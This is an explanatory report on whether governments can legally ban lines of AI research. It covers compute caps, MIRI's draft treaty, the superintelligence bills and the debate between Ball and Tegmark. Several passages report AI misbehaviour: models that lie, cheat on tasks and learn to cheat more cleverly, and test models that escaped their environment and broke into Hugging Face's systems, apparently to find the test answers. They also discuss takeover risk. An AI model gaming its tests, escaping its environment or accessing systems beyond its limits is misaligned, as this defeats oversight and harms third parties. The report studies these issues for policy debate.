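# Whether governments can ban lines of AI research by law

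## What it would mean to ban a line of AI research

A research ban is a law that forbids a kind of research itself, rather than the sale or use of what it produces. Whether governments can ban lines of AI research became a practical question in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress. It would prohibit superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) and halt work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). In the UK, more than 70 MPs and peers backed a similar bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The US bill is still in committee, but Sanders intends to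 revive it when the new Congress meets in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, published their own plans, which would slow or limit the technology but not stop it.

### Research, development, deployment and use

A law can apply to AI research, development, deployment or use. Research produces knowledge about how to build AI. For example, a team might try a new training algorithm on a small model to see whether it learns faster. In development, engineers build a particular system, for instance by running the long computation that trains a new chatbot. In deployment, a company makes the finished system available by selling access to it or giving it to its own staff. Use is what people then do with the system, such as running emotion-detection software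 on employees.

The European Union's AI Act bans the use of AI to detect emotions in workplaces and schools, but it doesn't ban research into emotion detection. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*, thinks the law should mostly restrict uses rather than training, because most people who train AI systems are doing harmless work with academic or expressive purposes. Gyges would still accept disclosure and government supervision for training at the largest scale. In November, a House of Commons committee went further and called for a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and testing, as the Society for Computers and Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

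The line between research and development is hard to draw because, at a frontier laboratory (one that builds the most capable systems), the same model can be both an experiment and a product. Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, as Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Testing an idea properly therefore takes a large training run, and a successful run produces a model the company can sell. The company's staff can also use that model to write code and plan experiments for its successor, so giving them access to it is a step in the next round of research.

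Anthropic recently postponed the pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This halted development but spared research. The halt was easy to define because a single enormous computation has a start date, but it was not easy to check. Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for both the old date and the new one.

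Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The boundary between restricted and exempt work is much less clear here. The rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies. Under a statute, inspectors and judges would make that decision, and they might not find it any easier. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also improves the product.

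### Compute, data and algorithms

A modern AI system is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer runs an example through the function, scores the result, and slightly adjusts each number in the direction that would have improved the score, then repeats this an enormous number of times. The score that training increases is called the training objective. For a language model in pretraining, the objective is accuracy at predicting the next word of a text.

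In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the consequences of its actions instead of from examples to copy. The system tries something, a reward signal scores the result, and the training process makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the task is to write a program, the reward might be one point for every automated test the program passes. The mathematics doesn't limit what the reward can measure, so it could also be based on whether a person clicked, came back the next day or changed their mind.

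Progress in AI depends mainly on three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a system, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Data is what the system learns from. Algorithms are the methods, and algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to address all three, because an advance in one can make up for a restriction on another.

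Under a fixed compute cap, capability can keep rising as methods improve. Suppose a law caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP and, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for any given capability every year. After three years, a legal training run at the cap could achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the original methods. To hold capability still, a regulator would have to cut the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period, and each cut would bring more ordinary work under the rule. The US bill uses 10²⁵ operations as its threshold for an "advanced" system and would have the head of the new department adjust the figure annually, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

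The experiments that produce better methods can be far smaller than the training runs such a threshold catches. Scher cites a 2025 estimate by Barnett that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than about 10²¹ FLOP to develop. That is far below the US threshold and within reach of a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A compute cap would still hinder algorithmic progress somewhat, because some of the most important innovations show their value only at large scale, and a researcher without a large cluster might never find out which ideas matter. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research.

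Gyges cites China as a real case of one input making up for another. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese laboratories, most notably DeepSeek, responded with research that competes with American work at a fraction of the cost. But Gyges also reports widespread chip smuggling, so it is hard to say how much of the Chinese result came from better methods and how much from smuggled chips.

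Controls on algorithms alone would also fail, because companies could still buy more chips and run known methods on a larger scale. They could also improve their training data, for example by having one model write material for the next. Scher concedes that treaty drafters might struggle even to define an improvement in data.

### What a ban can aim at

The superintelligence bills forbid a kind of system, whatever methods or machines produce it. This has the advantage of naming what people fear, but nobody can observe such a system until somebody has built it, so drafters also cover earlier steps. The UK bill would monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

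A law could instead name a capability, something that present or near-future systems might do, and the leading candidate is the ability to design new AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he wants legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. His plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It would measure this partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word, although Diario TI reports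 that OpenAI's chief scientist finds the score hard to compare between laboratories.

More fundamentally, capability tests can show that a model can do something, but they can't yet establish the most it could do, as Scher acknowledges. A model that fails a test may pass it later with better instructions or a little extra training.

Some proposals target the training objective rather than capability. Suppose a company trains two chatbots by reinforcement learning. One is rewarded when its code passes automated tests, the other when users return the next day or change their vote. The second can increase its reward by changing people. This report uses "optimising humans" to mean training a system on a reward that depends on what people do or believe. The two chatbots might share their algorithm, their chips and most of their data, and differ only in the few lines of code that compute the reward,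 so a limit on compute could not separate them. Training a chatbot on users' ratings of its answers also counts as optimising humans, because the reward depends on what people think.

A law could also ban a method, or class of algorithm. Scher suggests that a treaty might prohibit research into decentralised training, which spreads one training run over many separate sites, because this kind of training would undermine inspections built around large data centres. An inspector with access to the code could look for a named method. But researchers may reach the same result with a different algorithm that the law doesn't mention, and a general method can be used in harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

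Finally, a ban can aim at an input, most simply through a compute cap, a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train one system. Engineers can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, so a company knows in advance whether the run would be legal. A ban can also limit training data. One rule that Scher floats would hold computer code to 5% of a model's training data and also require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research skill, combining an input limit with a capability limit. The US bill also combines targets, with a permanent ban on an outcome and a temporary pause triggered by an input. Mixing targets seems sensible, since the ones that are easy to measure in advance are the weakest indicators of danger.

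### The legal tools

Criminal prohibition is the simplest tool. Under the US bill, some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Such a law might deter much research without many prosecutions, because investors avoid illegal projects and most researchers want a respectable career. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure depends heavily on whether people believe the state will enforce the law.

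Licensing permits the work under certain conditions. Amodei has proposed modelling AI rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft, in a passage that Amadori quotes in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*. Under his plan, public agencies or licensed private testers could block a model's training as well as its release. The draft international agreement behind Scher's paper would ban some research and allow other research under monitoring. The term "restricted research" covers both. In practice, licensing can amount to a ban if the regulator never grants a licence. A regulator who reviews research plans also has to predict where the research will lead, which researchers often can't do.

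Governments can also attach conditions to research money. A funding condition is much easier to pass than a law that imposes prison sentences, but it binds only those who take the money. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so a condition on public grants would constrain universities but hardly affect frontier AI companies.

Publication control lets research proceed but restricts who may learn of it. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop the publication of patent applications that bear on national security. Scher cites both as precedents for reviewing AI papers before they appear. A government order that stops publication in advance is a prior restraint, which raises constitutional problems. Publication control would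 also do little to slow a company that already keeps its best methods secret, though it might slow the company's imitators.

A government can control AI hardware without banning any idea. It can restrict who buys advanced chips, require owners to declare them, or demand that the chips run only approved models. Chips are easier to control than algorithms because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, whereas an algorithm may be short enough for one person to remember. Hardware controls are less effective against small experiments, which need few chips.

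### What "can" means

A government can ban a line of AI research in the sense of passing a valid statute that makes previously legal work a crime. A ban can also mean that nobody anywhere does the work, including intelligence agencies, which is far harder to achieve. People who say that a ban is possible often mean the first, while those who say that it is impossible often mean the second. A law that fell well short of stopping all the work could still slow it down.

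Several separate questions lie between the two:

- Can a statute define the research, so that a scientist knows what it forbids and an evader can't escape by renaming the work?
- May the state forbid it, given the protection that constitutions give to speech and academic freedom?
- Can inspectors find breaches, including a covert project, meaning forbidden research that a state, company or group carries on in secret?
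- Will rival states accept the same rule, and allow enough verification for each to have justified confidence that the others are keeping it?
- Will politicians pass any of this?

A choice that helps with one of these questions can hurt with another. A rule that covers every training run above 10²⁵ operations is fairly simple to write and check, but it applies to harmless systems as well as dangerous ones, which probably makes it harder to defend in court. A rule against one kind of reward would affect far less legitimate work, but enforcing it would require someone to read the code.

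## The case for banning dangerous AI research

Most people who want to ban AI research want to because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts human extinction if anybody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty to prevent that outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text and the reasons for it.

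Their argument for restricting research has four steps:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could kill everyone.
2. A compute cap would delay it, because the most capable systems need enormous training runs.
3. Better algorithms erode the cap, because the same capability takes less compute each year.
4. So governments must restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

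Many people accept the claim about danger and want a law against superintelligence, but never get as far as algorithms.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control of the result, as well as "strong public buy-in". According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the short statement appeared on 22 October 2025, and its first signatories included Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025. A note above the statement lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction, so people could sign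 without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

The text leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree and how much public support would be enough. Signatories also interpret it differently. In a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, thezvi, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk should be far lower, though it need not be zero, before anyone builds superintelligence.

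The Institute released a US poll at the same time, in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people can dislike the status quo, or have no view of it, without opposing the race.

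Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, doesn't expect companies to stop by themselves. He writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that each company feels it has to hurry because its competitors are hurrying. He notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt therefore wants an international moratorium and targeted regulation of the most powerful models. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified, as evidence that states can reach such agreements.

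ControlAI, the campaign group behind the UK bill, also wants to prohibit superintelligence while leaving other AI development alone. Its founder, Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the work, as several AI companies have proposed, would do nothing about the threat of extinction. This seems too strong. MIRI wants a halt so that researchers have time to make superintelligence safe, and a slowdown would give them some of that time. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, although they want to be ready for one lasting decades.

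### Why superintelligence might kill everyone

The argument that AI is dangerous begins with how companies train it. Training sets a model's billions of numbers automatically, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to explain why a model made a particular choice, predict what it would do in an unfamiliar situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Yet models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and some lie to users or cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

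Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from one that killed everyone.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, described similar evidence in a series of lectures in late 2026. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that pursue high scores, and when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He favours slowing down now but thinks shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

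All this is good evidence that developers can't reliably control the systems they already have. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view of how hard the problem is. The case for a ban nevertheless depends most on the premise of danger, because someone who rejects it can agree with everything MIRI says about algorithms and still see no reason to restrict them.

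### If the risk is only 10%

MIRI's staff think extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence soon, but they argue that even a 10% chance would be enough to justify a ban. Many experts give figures around that level. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These figures are personal judgements because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

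With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of human extinction from AI amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A ban that halved the risk would save 400 million lives in expectation, which could justify very large sacrifices. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

If extinction is nearly certain, almost any measure that might prevent it is worth trying. But if the risk is 10%, supporters of a research ban need to show how much of that risk it would remove, and whether a less restrictive measure would remove nearly as much. If, for illustration, licensing would cut the risk to 4% and a research ban would cut it to 3%, the ban would save 80 million more lives in expectation. But nobody can estimate these risks to within a percentage point, and a ban that led researchers to work in secret might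 increase the risk.

Scher and colleagues reply that licensing wouldn't work because nobody, including the regulators who would issue the licences, knows how to align a superintelligence. This is reasonable, but it relies on alignment being very hard, and the 10% figure was meant to make the argument work even for people who doubt that. A government that thought the problem was only moderately hard might choose licensing or a short pause instead.

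Supporters of a ban also argue against waiting for clearer evidence. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, and once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

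### Why a compute cap is not enough

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs that reach 10²⁴ FLOP but leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Such a cluster can perform about 10²² FLOP in a week, so it would need two years to reach the cap. But algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. The same 16 chips could then stay within the cap and, in a week, train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

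Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was introduced in 2017 and cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a treaty's thresholds obsolete with little warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI that doesn't resemble today's methods and needs far fewer chips.

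A regulator could respond by monitoring ever smaller machines, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and think it would be wrong in any case. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If people could train superintelligence on consumer hardware, they argue, the measures to prevent it would become onerous and would fail sooner. They therefore see a research ban today as a way to avoid much more intrusive controls later.

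The threefold trend comes from a period when laboratories had more and more chips to experiment with, so it might slow under a cap. But even at a twofold improvement per year, the hundredfold fall would take less than seven years. The argument for restricting algorithms is therefore strong for anyone who wants to delay superintelligence for decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. They expect that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter nearly all corporations and, at a guess, 99.9% of people, and would leave the police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest.

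### Thresholds and chips in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft includes a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
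|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with all code and data; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Illegal |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the threshold in the US bill. Some models had already exceeded the limit when MIRI published the draft, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models but could not retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for algorithmic progress that happens despite the ban. Exemptions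 could cover work such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. But it would affect some academics. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. States would track new chips from the factory onwards, and stop production at any plant where tracking wasn't possible. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

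### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII deals with research itself. It would restrict four kinds:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute needed to develop it;
- decentralised training methods that would allow people to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds;
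- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip research is on the list because the rest of the agreement depends on tracking chips. A new manufacturing method might let someone make chips outside the few factories that inspectors watch. More efficient chips would use less electricity, which would make them easier to hide.

Under the draft, research on particular applications would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general cognitive abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. A team could build a better tumour detector, but if the team's new training method also made general chatbots ten times cheaper to train, work on that method would probably become restricted.

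A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify all restricted research as controlled or prohibited. The article doesn't assign any of the four kinds to either class, so scientists couldn't tell from the treaty alone whether their project was illegal or only monitored. They could ask the division, which would interpret the categories and revise them as the field changed. In urgent cases the head of the technical body could change the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

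Each state would have to monitor controlled research on its territory and let the division review it. States could not carry out prohibited research or assist it elsewhere, and they would have to prevent everyone else within their jurisdiction from carrying it out. The draft counts funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing as assistance. The ban on assistance is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country that hires a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third. Banning teaching and publishing would raise free speech questions, which US courts never settled for the "born secret" rule on nuclear information.

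Article IX would have each state assign a domestic agency to explain the rules to researchers whose work comes close to what is banned, impose penalties, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The agency would also help foreign inspectors look for breaches, for example through interviews with researchers. Each state would set its own penalties. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

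The words "significantly" and "dramatically" in the first category are meant to keep the restriction narrow, but they may allow small improvements that add up to a large one. Twenty-three improvements of 5% each would together make training about three times as efficient, though none of them would look dramatic. An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by covering any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, which would include much harmless work. MIRI's narrower wording is easier to defend, but it leaves more to the judgment of the officials who apply it.

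### What the research article adds

An earlier draft treaty shows how a compute cap would work without an article restricting research. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulating those above 10²¹. He also proposed banning human-level AI and superintelligence, whether civilian or military. He defines "algorithmic improvement" and recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but his treaty doesn't restrict the research that causes this. Instead, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

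With a threefold improvement each year, the upper threshold set at those meetings would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP in a little over six years just to hold capability constant. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²¹ FLOP in less than a day. Inspectors who began by monitoring large data centres would eventually have to monitor small university clusters, and then even smaller ones. MIRI's research article is meant to keep the thresholds roughly where they are, but it would require officials to judge whether an idea is dangerous, which is much harder than counting operations.

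### The drafters' own doubts

Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses. They think the limit of 16 chips might have to come down to eight, although they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They also suspect that their definition of AI is too broad and may need refining to clearly exclude tools like spellcheckers. The alternative treaty's drafters say on the book's website that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

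More seriously, controls on training might not be enough. In August 2025 the MIRI team judged that existing models probably couldn't advance AI research much just by running. If models could do this, inspectors would also have to check what people were using them for, which is far harder than detecting a large training run. Christiano now expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, so the draft may need much stricter controls on use than it contains.

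The team also concedes that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI and America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It accepts that the agreement might still fail, because world leaders could one day have to choose between tolerating the danger of a covert project and leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. As of mid-2025, the team thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign, so it also proposed smaller steps, beginning with limited sharing of information.

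### Is a research ban too extreme?

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they take no pleasure in proposing it. They argue that nothing milder would work, because if better algorithms can lead to superintelligence, preventing superintelligence means stopping the research that produces those algorithms. They hope to limit the damage by keeping the restriction narrow, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. However, they admit that the ban may have to be fairly broad within AI.

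Some critics worry mainly about the power a ban would give the state. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would be "a drop in the bucket". They add that their treaty would forbid governments as well as companies to build superintelligence.

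That answer works better for the chip rules than for Article VIII. Governments routinely inspect industrial sites, but they seldom forbid people to teach a branch of computer science or track where its former practitioners work. Scher and colleagues recognise that officials could abuse such powers and suggest safeguards, including narrow legal authority and transparency. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because without a ban perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. This comparison assumes that superintelligence is coming soon and that someone could control it. If it is a long way off, the state would gain these powers decades before anyone needed them.

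## The case against banning AI research

Opponents of a research ban disagree about what governments should do instead. Some would regulate AI companies and their products but leave research free. Others, including the heads of several leading AI companies, would slow development under common rules. People in both groups argue that a ban would make AI more dangerous.

### Regulating products and companies

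Most safety law applies when people sell or use a technology, not when researchers work on it. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng want governments to treat AI the same way, and the EU's AI Act partly does so by exempting systems built solely for research. Under this approach, a hospital that used a faulty diagnostic model would be held responsible for the harm, but nobody would need permission to do the research that led to the model.

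Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, defended a version of this view in a late 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. They were debating the Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence (transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*). Ball compares AI models to the computers in a sandwich shop. Health inspectors check the kitchen but not the computers used to order the ham, because computers have too many uses for one set of safety rules to make sense.

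Ball would instead put controls at the points where AI could help someone cause physical harm. For example, a terrorist who designed a virus with an AI model would still need to obtain the virus's genetic material. Governments can require the companies that make such material to check each order for dangerous sequences, a policy that Ball worked on in government. The check works whichever model the terrorist used, even a stolen or foreign one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour this kind of resilience because they think limiting the spread of AI is infeasible.

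Otherwise, Ball would let companies build and release new technology unless they behaved recklessly or with gross negligence. Courts would make them pay for harm, and he notes that chatbot companies already face lawsuits over physical injuries. Safety standards would develop gradually from this experience. He thinks regulators who write standards without that experience tend to produce unrealistic and burdensome ones.

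Ball also prefers rules on companies to rules on models. He points out that aviation regulators check things like the chemistry of a turbine blade and how its maker manages risk, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash. An AI regulator could similarly inspect a company's security and its handling of warnings from staff, without deciding which algorithms are dangerous. Such rules would still apply when better methods reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model, because they wouldn't depend on the size of a training run. But they could miss a small group that needed little money or compute.

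His objection to approving models in advance is mainly political. AI will threaten many established businesses and professions. If an agency could reject a model because it might cause extinction, those groups would press it to reject models for other reasons, such as job losses.

### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark replied that companies in other industries have to show that a powerful product is safe before they can sell it. His model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The FDA makes a company measure its drug's effects, and independent experts then decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The agency doesn't list every birth defect that a drug must not cause. An AI company would similarly have to show that it could keep a powerful system under control, and Tegmark thinks a law could require this without defining superintelligence.

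Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and Tegmark agreed that he had other industries' approval rules in mind. How much such a system would restrict research depends on when a company needs approval. A drug company can invent a medicine and test it in the laboratory before it asks for permission to sell it. In Tegmark's account, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it starts construction. If AI companies had to meet a similar standard before training a superintelligence, none could do so today, and the licensing system would amount to a ban.

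Ball had also complained that the Institute's statement didn't explain how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *aisn 65 measuring automation and superintelligence*. This is a reasonable defence of a petition, but legislators would still need those details.

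Liability is the weakest part of Ball's position, as he partly concedes. If someone used a company's model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, lawsuits would bankrupt the company and still leave most of the damage unpaid, and if everyone died, nobody could sue. Tegmark argued that society can learn from its mistakes with cars but not with hydrogen bombs, and that superintelligence is more like the bombs. He would let companies keep building controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and the protein-folding system AlphaFold. He would rather wait 20 years for a safe superintelligence than rush to build one in three years.

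A model can do harm even if its developer doesn't release it, as Ball suspected companies would choose to do with any model that seemed able to overthrow the government. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and one of them was unreleased, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to that model, but rules on companies could have if they covered internal testing. The incident is therefore a stronger argument against regulating products alone than against Ball's whole approach.

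### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's control, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

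The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth used a car to explain how pacing differs from a pause. A pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, or at least not one that the driver can't turn off.

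Prominent signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies welcomed the idea in statements to CNN (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). But the signatories disagreed about what should follow. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race "to survive" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder). The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would support any particular law.

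### Amodei's plan

Two months later, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned systems might do. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

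Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act by themselves, so researchers would have learned little from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

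His September plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with China in four stages, beginning with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

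Amodei's November proposals for legislation would let officials block a model's training. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and officials could also stop the internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out these rules. They would make frontier training a form of restricted research, since an official could forbid a particular project before it started. The proposals also include a wait before a new model can help to improve its successor, which is a short ban on one kind of research.

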